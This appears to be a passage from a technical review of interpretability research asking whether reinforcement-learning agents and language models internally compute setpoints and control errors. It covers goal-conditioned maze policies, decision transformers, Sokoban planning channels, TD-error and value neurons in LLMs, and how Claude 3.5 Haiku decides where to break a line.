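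Ablations by Lei and colleagues suggest that the gains do not come from a comparator. On the large AntMaze task, the success rate was 85.4 per cent both with and without the bonus for differences in that set of runs. With only one piece, attention has nothing to choose between, yet the module still reached 77 per cent. Removing the gates lowered the success rate to 60 per cent. The bonus has a learned strength that starts close to zero, and training left it about there on four of the six tasks the researchers inspected. The ablation therefore removed a comparison that the network was barely using, and a comparator that the network had learned to use might matter more.

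In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies use the distances in the goal's code. In a simulated maze, a program can compute the exact number of steps between any two places. They replaced the learned code with exact distances from up to 256 landmarks to the goal and left everything else unchanged. They made nine comparisons across five tasks and two training algorithms. The exact code did better in two and worse in one, and the other six showed no clear difference.

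Sakib and colleagues then corrupted the exact distances. At its most extreme, one kind of noise kept nearby goals in the right order but partly reversed the order of distant ones. Success on the large AntMaze task fell by 6.4 percentage points with one algorithm and 5.1 with the other, but neither drop was statistically significant. Finally, they gave each square of the maze a list of random numbers as its code. With the first algorithm, success was 31.9 per cent, compared with 30.0 with exact distances and 32.2 with learned ones. They conclude that these policies extract little from the goal's code beyond which goal it is.

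This rules out a comparator that relies on the geometry of the goal code, because subtracting anything from a list of random numbers gives no information about distance. A policy that works with random codes has to learn from the recorded runs what each code means. It may translate the code into a location and compare that with its own, or it may learn a separate response to each goal. Success rates can't distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher could look for the goal's location in the activations after the first few layers. If it is there, changing that encoded location should redirect the robot.

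The same random codes raised success on the large AntMaze task by about 40 points when they described the robot's own position and were added to the state instead of the goal. Only two of the 29 numbers in the robot's observation give its position. Sakib and colleagues found a simpler remedy that needs no map. They added sines and cosines of those two numbers at random frequencies, which raised success from 32 to 84 per cent. The benefit didn't carry over to tasks with a robot arm, or to a simple point moving through a maze, where position already makes up much of the observation. It is still unclear why the method helps, but a comparator with an exact target and an imprecise reading of the present state would still compute an imprecise error.

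This also suggests another explanation for the gains from *DAGR*. Attention to the current state may help mainly because it gives the policy a second, richer description of where it is. *DAGR*'s 82 per cent on the same task is close to the result with sines and cosines. When Sakib and colleagues combined state and goal through a simpler kind of attention, success rose by 23 points. When the policy already had a code for the robot's position, the same change added only 9 points, which could be chance.

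### Supplying the difference itself

Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, move the subtraction out of the policy altogether. Their method is a contrastive one that scores actions by minus the distance. At every step it encodes the goal and the current position with the same network, subtracts one from the other,

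v = ψ(goal) − ψ(current position)

and gives the actor the direction and length of v in place of the goal. The actor still receives the full state, because a robot arm that has to push an object must know which side of it the arm is on.

An actor that receives the state and the goal's coordinates can work out the difference between them, but it doesn't necessarily learn to use it well. On the easiest of three tasks in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, such an actor succeeded in 4.4 per cent of episodes. When it received the direction and length of v instead of the goal's coordinates, with no other change to the method, it succeeded in 74.2 per cent. Extra capacity doesn't explain this, because a larger actor that still received the raw goal reached only 4.7 per cent. But when the robot had to push a block out of its way, the actor with the raw goal did better, apparently because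 the other one rarely reached the goal early in training and so had little to learn from. Swaminathan and colleagues solved this by sending the agent to places it had already visited during training.

Part of the gain may come from the learned embedding rather than the subtraction. A wall can make the direct line to a goal conflict with the shortest route. For pairs of places in a U-shaped maze where this happens, moving to reduce the distance between embeddings gave a correct first step 71 per cent of the time. Testing an actor that receives the plain difference in coordinates would help separate the two effects.

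Next, the researchers changed only the direction input to a trained policy. In the maze, reversing the direction cut success from 45.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Replacing it with zero or with the direction of a different goal also reduced success substantially. In a task where a robot pushes a puck, reversal cut success from 35.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the robot still touched the puck often. The edit therefore damaged steering and left other abilities in place, as the correction test requires. The designers supplied the difference, as they did with the drone, so the result isn't evidence that networks learn comparators. But because this policy certainly contains an error signal, researchers could use it as a benchmark for a search method before applying the method to an ordinary goal-conditioned policy.

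An agent can receive an error signal that reaches zero at the target and still not stay there. Swaminathan and colleagues therefore report both how many episodes reach the goal and how much time the agent spends near it. On a harder pushing task, agents that had trained only on the final goal kept the cylinder in the target area for 39 per cent of the steps after first getting it there. Agents that received the same error signal but had also trained on intermediate targets kept it there for 66 per cent, although fewer of their episodes reached the goal. They had pursued each intermediate target for 25 steps, which gave them practice at holding still.

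### The return still to be earned

In a decision transformer, the supplied goal is an amount of reward. The model learns from recorded games to predict the next action from the current observation and the return-to-go, which is the total reward that the player went on to earn in the rest of that game. To use the model, someone chooses a target. After every step, the surrounding program subtracts what the agent has received:

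return-to-go = target − reward received so far

Return-to-go is an error signal for accumulated reward, and the comparator that computes it is a line of ordinary code outside the network. If the model receives only the latest return-to-go, it can't recover the original target. A run with a target of 10 that has earned 4 and a run with a target of 6 that has earned nothing both give the model an input of 6, so a search of the activations for the original target would fail.

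In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom (2023) analyzed a very small model of this kind, which has one layer with two attention heads. At each step, the model receives only the return-to-go and a partial view of a grid. The agent has to reach a green square while obstacles move about at random. The game ends when the agent reaches the square, which earns up to 1 and less if it takes longer, or hits a wall or an obstacle, which earns −1. Bloom trained the model on games recorded while another agent was still learning, so they included good and bad play.

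The requested return changes what the model does:

| Requested return | Obstacles | Green square |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | does not avoid them | avoids it |
| 0 | avoids them | avoids it |
| 0.9 | avoids them | enters it |

These three settings produced roughly the returns requested, but between them the relation between requested and actual return was S-shaped. One would expect a straighter line if the model regulated its final score. Bloom argues that the test is unfair because the recordings contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few low positive ones. An intermediate positive score also requires reaching the square after a particular number of steps while the obstacles move unpredictably.

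In this game, the agent receives no reward until the last step, so subtracting rewards never changes the return-to-go during play. The requested return therefore works as a fixed instruction. The network seems to use it more through separate responses to different situations than through a comparison. When Bloom replaced the output of one attention head with its average, a model with a requested return of −1 no longer avoided the green square when approaching from above. Removing that head made no such difference when the model approached from the left, but removing the block of neurons after the attention heads did. If both cases relied on a shared comparison between the requested return and the square's value, the same removal would probably have stopped the avoidance from both directions.

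Bloom also traced how the model avoids obstacles when the requested return is high. The return-to-go enters the network as a vector that favours moving forward, which the second head can pass on. If the square ahead is empty, the head attends to this vector. If the square is occupied, the head attends to the observation instead, which removes the vector's contribution and adds one against moving forward. Removing this head made the agent walk into obstacles. Bloom describes the results as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, and the way the model encodes its view may have affected them. The model received the grid's object labels as quantities, with 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so the input value for an obstacle was three-quarters of the value for the goal.

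## Ruling out plans and value estimates

Plans can be mistaken for setpoints, and changes in value estimates for control errors. Some agents work out their moves in advance, and the planned moves predict very well where the agent will end up. Many networks also estimate how likely they are to succeed. The change in that estimate from one moment to the next is a kind of error and can jump when something goes wrong, but it compares two predictions, whereas a control error compares a state with a target. Probes can find plans and value estimates, and editing them changes behaviour, so a researcher looking for a control loop has to rule them out.

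### Plans in a puzzle game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a marked target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Looking ahead helps because one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Much of the research on planning inside trained agents uses DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that plays Sokoban. Its memory consists of grids with one cell for each square of the board. The version described here has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The network learned from reward alone, without a simulator of the game or a search procedure, yet it plays Sokoban better than MuZero, a well-known agent that has both.

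Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in a DRC agent that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. They guessed that the network would encode two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. A linear probe given only one layer's 32 activations at a square predicted both facts about that square far better than a probe on the raw board did. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped very little, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

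Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board. The directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Several paths grew at once from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a longer path replaced an initial direct one that turned out to be blocked. In others, the network reassigned a box to a different target. The researchers also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became better at predicting what the agent would later do.

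To test whether the plan drives behaviour, the researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and rotated and mirrored them to make 200. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used a second set of 200 levels to test the route of a box in the same way.

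| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the trained ones, and their success rates varied widely from one set to another. The gap is still large, though. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route.

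### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a DRC agent trained on 10 by 10 boards and found that they could read its plan from individual channels, without a probe. One channel, for example, has high activations at the squares from which a box will move right. They classed 59 of the network's 96 memory channels as path channels. Eight others mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, eight encode the next action, and 21 have no clear interpretation.

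The researchers then erased the values the path channels carried over from earlier steps, while still letting the network recompute those channels from its latest observation. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Some of that difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

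Editing the path channels for boxes produced the intended next action in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing those for the agent's own movement did so in 53.2 per cent. Editing along directions found by probes succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes giving weight to any channel that helps predict the plan, including channels that are merely correlated with it.

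Because the plan is encoded in individual channels, the researchers could examine the weights that build it. In a convolutional network, these weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how the activation at one square affects the squares around it.

Kernels applied to the input image produce the first activations next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then lengthen each path by a square or so at a time. If the activation for "right" is high at one square, a forward kernel raises it at the next square to the right, while a backward kernel raises it at the square to the left, extending the path back from the target. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction to another, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops the path. If a path runs into an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative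 activation back along it and erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative.

Two paths sometimes conflict, for instance when a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. At the square where the paths split, the channels for "down" and "right" suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good paths, a slight bias in the weights determined the choice within a few steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active. If two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, separate long-term channels hold the later move until the earlier one is over.

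This account is unusually well supported because the researchers used it to change the network in a way that training never did. They multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which stabilises longer paths, and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. They also found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Why a plan isn't a setpoint

A setpoint represents a state, whereas a plan represents actions. Suppose an agent on a line stands at 3 and has to reach 7. Its plan is to take four steps to the right. After it has taken two steps and reached 5, something knocks it back to 2. If it carries out the rest of the plan, it stops at 4. An agent that stores 7 as a setpoint and steps towards it takes five more steps and reaches 7.

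The Sokoban agent is less rigid, since it updates its paths with every new observation. Bush and colleagues saw its plan adapt when they made walls appear and disappear in the middle of a level. But such a plan fails the test of stability under disturbance, because it changes when a setpoint would stay the same. The target squares do stay fixed, and the network has channels for them. However, the targets are visible in every observation, so these channels may be percepts, like the cheese channels in the maze agent.

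The route-editing experiments also differ from retargeting in that the edit changed the route, but the boxes still ended on the targets. Other plan edits could be harder to recognise. For example, extending a path to a different target could send a box there, and a researcher who recorded only the destination might conclude that the target had changed. The researcher could check by making the edit once, removing it, and then pushing the box off its new path. If the edit had changed only the plan, the agent would work out another from the board and might well choose the original target again, whereas an agent whose stored target had changed would push the box towards the new target again.

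Someone who favours the control-theoretic reading could reply that every square on a planned path is a setpoint for a lower loop. In the hierarchy that Powers and colleagues propose, a plan could be a schedule of reference values for the lower systems. This describes many robots well. For example, a walking robot's plan might have a doorway as its next waypoint, and the loop that moves its legs would correct every slip on the way there.

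In Sokoban, however, a legal move always succeeds, so a lower loop would have nothing to correct. Making some moves fail wouldn't show whether such a loop exists. If a push to the right failed, the box would still be on a square where the "right" channel is high, so the agent would push again without comparing anything. Knocking the box onto a square beside the path would be more informative. A loop that used the planned square as its setpoint would bring the box back to the path, even if a new path from where it landed would be shorter. Given how the kernels work, the DRC agent would more likely take the new path.

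The kernels extend paths backward from wherever the targets are, so they work for every arrangement of targets. Editing the channels that mark targets would therefore test Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search more directly than editing a path would. Sokoban is a favourable case because the board maps naturally onto the network's memory, but researchers have also decoded planned moves from a language-model agent, whose activations have no such map.

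### Temporal-difference errors

Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the path channels also resemble a value estimate, an internal prediction of the reward still to come. Targets add positive activation along a path, obstacles add negative activation, and the agent takes the path with the stronger activation. But the agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so a proper value estimate would be lower for a longer path, and the activations don't reflect length. The agent tends to take short paths because they connect box and target sooner and then inhibit competing paths. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer of two paths.

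If an agent receives one point for success and nothing otherwise, its value estimate is simply its expected chance of success. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures how far one step has changed that expectation:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the value estimate, r is the reward received during the step, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards slightly less weight. Suppose γ is 1 and a step brings no reward but raises the expected chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7. The TD error is then 0 + 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the agent succeeds on the next step, the error is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, and if it fails, the error is −0.7. Training programs use these errors to improve the estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of +0.4 would move the earlier estimate from 0.3 to 0.34.

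A control error is easy to confuse with a TD error because both are differences between two quantities, but neither V(now) nor V(next) is a target. For example, a robot might be 10 metres from its charger, behind a door that has always been locked. It has learned that it will never get through, so its value estimate stays at zero. Its TD error is also zero, because everything is going as predicted, but its control error is 10 metres. If someone unlocks the door and the robot's chance of reaching the charger jumps to 0.8, the TD error is +0.8 for one moment, and the control error is still 10 metres.

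The reverse case is an agent making steady progress. Let γ be 0.9 and let the reward be one point on arrival. The agent's value is 1 at one step from the goal, 0.9 at two steps and 0.81 at three. As it approaches, its control error shrinks at every step, but its TD error stays at zero because the value rises at exactly the rate the discount implies. If something knocks the agent back from two steps to three, the TD error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or about −0.17.

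In this example the value estimate tracks the distance to the goal perfectly, so a probe for distance would find it. But the estimate is the same on both sides of the goal, so it doesn't indicate which way the agent should go. When an agent passes its goal, a control error changes sign, while a value estimate rises and then falls. A researcher can separate the three signals by moving the agent across its goal and by holding it away from the goal until it learns to expect this.

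### TD errors in a language model

Training programs normally compute TD errors outside the policy, in order to adjust its weights. A language model with fixed weights can nevertheless learn from rewards described in its input, so its activations might contain such errors. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out an earlier result by Wang and colleagues which shows that this is possible in principle. With suitable weights, a transformer can carry out one round of TD learning per layer. Each layer in effect updates a list of numbers w, from which it computes values:

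w(next layer) = w + Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ

The sum runs over the steps described in the text, and φ and φ′ describe the states before and after each step. R is the reward, and the expression in brackets is the TD error. The result applies to weights chosen for the purpose and does not show what a model learns from ordinary text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for such errors in a real language model. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, played a simple game 100 times. In each round it chose left or right and saw an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again and received points. Each game lasted 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven. The model often found the best choices, but a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance.

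The researchers fitted Q-learning to the model's choices. This standard learning rule estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates with TD errors. It described the choices about 5 per cent better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers and looked for features that correlated with the fitted rule's TD errors. The best feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of the errors' variance. Its activation also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the choices halfway through a game.

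Setting this one feature to zero before each choice made the model earn significantly less and behave less like the Q-learning rule. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation to zero didn't make the model's choices less like the rule's. Reversing the TD feature and amplifying it tenfold weakened the correlations with values and TD errors in later layers.

In a second task, Llama read the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5 by 5 grid and had to predict the next one. Four features from four layers had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD errors. Removing them made the predictions much worse, while removing uncorrelated features from the same layers changed little. This control is weaker than it looks because the uncorrelated features may have been inactive throughout the task, in which case setting them to zero does nothing. Removing equally active features that carried other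 information would have been a fairer comparison.

The third task shows most clearly that these signals aren't control errors, because it had no reward or goal, and so no target from which an error could be measured. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes in three clusters, and predicted the next word. Demircan and colleagues compared its features with a form of TD learning that predicts which nodes will come up later. The highest correlation with these TD errors was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a measure of how surprising the next word was. Removing the best feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. The first figure is near the best possible, since each node leads at random to one of about four others.

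The game with apples and oranges doesn't test the distinction, because the model was told to get as many points as possible. A researcher could instead tell the model to reach five points per round and then give it a steady two. A TD error would fade as the model came to expect two points, but a control error would stay at three. Demircan and colleagues also trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, so their features can't show whether the model uses the same TD signal in every task.

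### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals while models solved mathematics problems and other tasks. They trained a probe, a small network that used all the numbers in the residual stream at a given layer to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. They then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight, until about 1 per cent were left. The predictions hardly got worse, and the researchers called the remaining inputs value neurons, where "neuron" means one number in the residual stream.

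The predictions are only moderately good before the model starts to answer. Xu and colleagues measure how often a question the model goes on to solve gets a higher score than one it fails, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for the models' own stated confidence. For the smallest model, question length predicted success better than value neurons on both sets. After the model had answered, value neurons mostly scored above 0.8 on another set of mathematics problems.

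To measure TD errors, Xu and colleagues estimated how each paragraph of a solution changed the model's chances of answering correctly. They stopped the model at the end of each paragraph, let it complete the solution several times, and counted the correct answers. If three completions out of ten succeed before a paragraph and seven out of ten after it, the paragraph's TD error is about +0.4. The researchers kept only paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below -0.3 and trained a second probe to predict the error from the activations. This probe also worked with only a small fraction of its inputs, which they named dopamine neurons after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected.

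The evidence for the dopamine neurons is weaker than their name suggests. In selected examples, neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaks clearly when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. But averaged over all layers, the correlation between predicted and measured TD errors was only 0.281, and it fell to 0.152 when the researchers included paragraphs with errors as small as 0.1. The signal is still useful. When the researchers had a model write four versions of each next paragraph and keep the one with the highest predicted error, average accuracy on a mathematics test across three models was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when the choice was random.

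The ablations produced much larger effects. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in the test. After the researchers set its value neurons in a single layer to zero, the results were:

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 hardly changed the model's accuracy on factual questions, which rose by 3.6 points on one set and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

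A collapse to 1.2 per cent is strange if the model has lost only an estimate of its chances. A student who can't judge whether a proof is going well should still get many easy problems right. The neurons may also have another function that reasoning needs, and the probe may rely on them because damage or disorder there predicts failure. The results on factual questions don't rule this out, because a small disturbance is more likely to disrupt a mathematical solution of many paragraphs than a short factual answer. The researchers also tested several other groups of neurons known to matter, including ones with unusually large activations, and ablating those did less damage than ablating the value neurons. They still list large activations as a possible confound, leave open whether a new probe would select the same neurons, and call the ablations preliminary. They also credit an independent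 replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results.

A value neuron would count as a perceived state in a control loop, and a dopamine neuron as the loop's error signal, only if the model used the value estimate to correct its behavior.

### When a value estimate sets off a correction

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a signal that comes closer. The researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt was right. They compared the model's activations before and after the word that satisfied the rule, in the first paragraph after the model had discovered it. The average difference gave a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open language model.

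This direction tracked the model's confidence in other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, the activation along it dropped sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards high value made it backtrack less. Steering also changed the model's answer when the researchers asked whether its solution was likely correct. The effect reversed when they asked whether it was likely incorrect, so the direction doesn't simply favour the word "yes".

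One could describe this as a feedback loop that controls the expected chance of success. When the model's estimate of its chances falls, it acts to restore them. In that description, steering changes the estimate, like making a speedometer read too low. The estimate can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the chance of success. Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer a particular word, which raised the value signal at that word. When asked to use the word in names in a program, those models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under steering towards high value.

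A value estimate that triggers backtracking is a borderline case because it has no direction. A low value can lead a model to try something else without specifying what to change, much as the fly's PFL2 cells speed up a turn without determining its direction. The model also needn't store a target. A threshold below which backtracking becomes likely would be enough, as it is for shivering in Romanovsky's account of body temperature.

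A direction found by contrasting rewarded with punished outcomes may contain little about the particular goal. *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models*, a summary of work at New York University, describes language models trained to move through mazes made of emoji, with a reward for reaching one kind of tile and a punishment for another. The tiles were emoji without emotional associations, such as a ruler and a card index, and swapping which one earned the reward gave the same effects. Contrasting the activations for moves onto the two kinds of tile gave a direction that also separated right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Steering along it changed how often the model backtracked, even in a model that had never been trained on the mazes. The direction seems to represent how well things are going in general, and training had linked the tiles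 to it.

### The slope of a value estimate

Value estimates and control errors are closer than this suggests in one respect, because the slope of a value estimate can be an error signal. Suppose the expected remaining cost of being at position x is

V(x) = (x − 10)²

The cost V is 9 at both position 7 and position 13, so an agent can't tell from the cost alone which way to move. The slope of V, 2(x − 10), is −6 at position 7, zero at the target of 10, and +6 at position 13. An agent that pushes in proportion to minus the slope therefore follows the proportional rule with a setpoint of 10. As before, the network needn't store the 10, because the slope can also be written as 2x − 20. In a maze, where the cost depends on the route, the slope points along the corridors rather than straight at the goal.

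In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose that a recurrent policy's memory encodes this slope. With several state variables, the slope is a list of numbers called the gradient, one for each variable. They argue that the best action depends only on the gradient. Engineers usually suppose that the memory holds an estimate of whatever the policy can't observe, and the gradient is only part of that estimate. The paper proves that certain recurrent networks can reproduce the gradient exactly if their weights satisfy particular conditions. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the gradient is the estimated state multiplied by a fixed matrix. Since the target in that problem is zero, this is an estimated control error multiplied by a gain.

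Networks can provably do this, but training may not lead them to. The researchers tested six kinds of recurrent network on a simulated system that oscillates when left alone. The policy has to bring the system to rest while observing only one of its variables. They computed the correct gradient for 500 optimal runs and fitted a linear probe to predict it from each network's memory. The system's true state already predicts 87 per cent of the gradient's variance, so a probe on a network that only estimated the state would do about as well. The informative measure is therefore how far the probe exceeds this baseline, which the researchers recalculated for the states each network visited.

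After training on reward alone, only one of the six designs, S6, clearly exceeded the level expected from the state, by 4.9 percentage points. Four were at about that level, and the LSTM was 14 points below it. The researchers then added a second training objective that pushed a linear readout of the memory towards the gradient computed by the critic, the network that estimates value during training. With this objective, five of the six designs clearly exceeded the level, by between 5.5 and 8.8 points, so most of the gradient code came from the added objective. The objective also improved the performance of simulated humanoid robots, but that doesn't show what policies trained on reward alone compute.

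The S6 result is the most interesting one for the search for setpoints because S6 wasn't trained to represent the gradient. However, the probe shows only that the gradient information is present. The experiment also couldn't reveal a stored target, because the target was the system's zero point. A follow-up could train S6 to bring the system to rest at several points, check whether the gradient code changes sign at each one, and edit that code to see whether the policy corrects an error that doesn't exist.

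## A comparison traced step by step in a language model: where to break a line

A language model that continues text wrapped at a fixed width needs a different target for each document, whereas the S6 network's target was always zero. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line. Haiku separately encodes the line width and the number of characters so far in the current line, then compares them.

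### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, each ending in a newline character. A language model has to predict the newline like any other token. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens, without the number of characters in each token or the width of the page.

In the paper's main example, the line width is 50 characters. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes 10 with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should break the line. If the text gives the atomic number as 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

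The text doesn't specify its line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the width is between 49 and 52. The researchers studied widths from 15 to 150 characters by removing the newlines from ordinary prose and inserting new ones at each width. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

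### Finding the right quantities

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. In hindsight, they write, they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They hadn't thought to separate the two, and they didn't expect the model to encode the width only at newline tokens. They had also started with probes for a single direction in the activations.

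They made progress with sparse features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For the aluminum example, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing how features strengthen or weaken one another on one input. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line fed into features for being close to the end of the line. These combined with features for the expected word "aluminum" to predict a newline. Dozens of other features seemed vaguely related to newlines, but their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on the artificially wrapped texts.

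Someone studying another model could follow the same order: choose a task that the model does well and whose quantities a program can calculate, trace the features on one example, and plot each feature against each quantity before training probes or editing activations. The early failure also suggests that, in any search for setpoints, a model may encode the goal at one token and its progress at another even if a probe for the distance to the goal finds nothing at the current token.

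### A count on a curve

A linear probe predicts Haiku's character count very well after the first layers (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the curve's variance. The sparse features also suggest that the path isn't straight, because ten of them respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. These ranges get wider as the count rises.

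One reason the counts lie on a curve is that a curve bending through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without ever longer vectors. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable points would need either very large activations or very small gaps. Transformers also rescale their activations before using them, which squeezes distant points on a line together.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a single dimension would make the comparison with the width impossible. An attention head compares two vectors by their inner product, and for single numbers that is ordinary multiplication. A count of 42 and a width of 100 would give 4,200, while a count of 49 and a width of 50 would give only 2,450, although the second line is almost full. However, one extra dimension holding a constant would solve this problem, because

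(−count, 1) · (1, width) = width − count

Resolution is therefore the stronger reason for a curve in six dimensions.

The model builds the count from token lengths, which the first layer's inputs already reflect. For the first few tokens of a line, one attention head in that layer attends only to the last newline, and its output favours counts from 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40, adjusted for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line. Five of them together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

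### How attention heads find the remainder

Each newline's activations encode the length of the line it ends. The model uses attention heads to compare that length with the current count. A head multiplies the current token's activations by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activations by another to get a key. The larger the inner product of the query and an earlier token's key, the more the head attends to that token.

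A simplified version shows how this can measure a remainder. Place a count i on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width k on the same circle at 2k degrees. The inner product of the two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when the line is full. If the head first rotates the count forward by 16 degrees, the inner product becomes

cos(2° × (k − i − 8))

which is highest when 8 characters are left. A count of 42 with a width of 50 gives the maximum, and so does a count of 92 with a width of 100, so one rotation works for every width. The fly's compass circuit compares heading with goal by a similar use of shifted copies.

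The peak on this circle is too broad to be useful. With 3 characters left instead of 8, the score drops only from 1 to 0.985. On a second circle with 10 degrees per character, it would drop to 0.64, but that circle repeats every 36 characters. Combining the two circles gives a sharper peak with only weak repeats. Haiku's curve is close to a combination of such circles and also has weak repeats, which the researchers call ringing.

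In Haiku's residual stream, the codes for count and width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, but even then their similarity is only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the matrices of one attention head, which they call a boundary head, the similarity rose to almost 1 and its peak moved to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full.

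A single boundary head can't distinguish every number of characters left in the line, because its response rises to a peak and falls again, taking the same values on both sides. One of Haiku's heads, for example, produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets. In one layer, three heads vary most over different ranges of characters left, and their summed output traces a curve in two dimensions, with a distinct, evenly spaced point for each number. Other layers contain similar sets, usually of about three heads.

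### Does the next word fit?

The model can't decide where to break a line from the number of characters left on it alone, because 8 characters are enough for "tin" but too few for "aluminum" and the space before it. Late in the network, the model encodes the number of characters left and the length of the expected next word in nearly perpendicular directions.

If the remainder is plotted on a horizontal axis and the word length on a vertical one, the example is at the point (8, 10). The diagonal where the two numbers are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, and this point lies on the side where the model should break the line. If both numbers lay along the same axis, the model could read only their sum. It couldn't distinguish a remainder of 8 and a word of 10 from a remainder of 10 and a word of 8, although only the second word fits.

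In Haiku, the boundary is a plane in three dimensions. The researchers computed it from average activations and tested it on real data. It had an AUC of 0.91, which means that it correctly ranks a place where the line should break against one where it shouldn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

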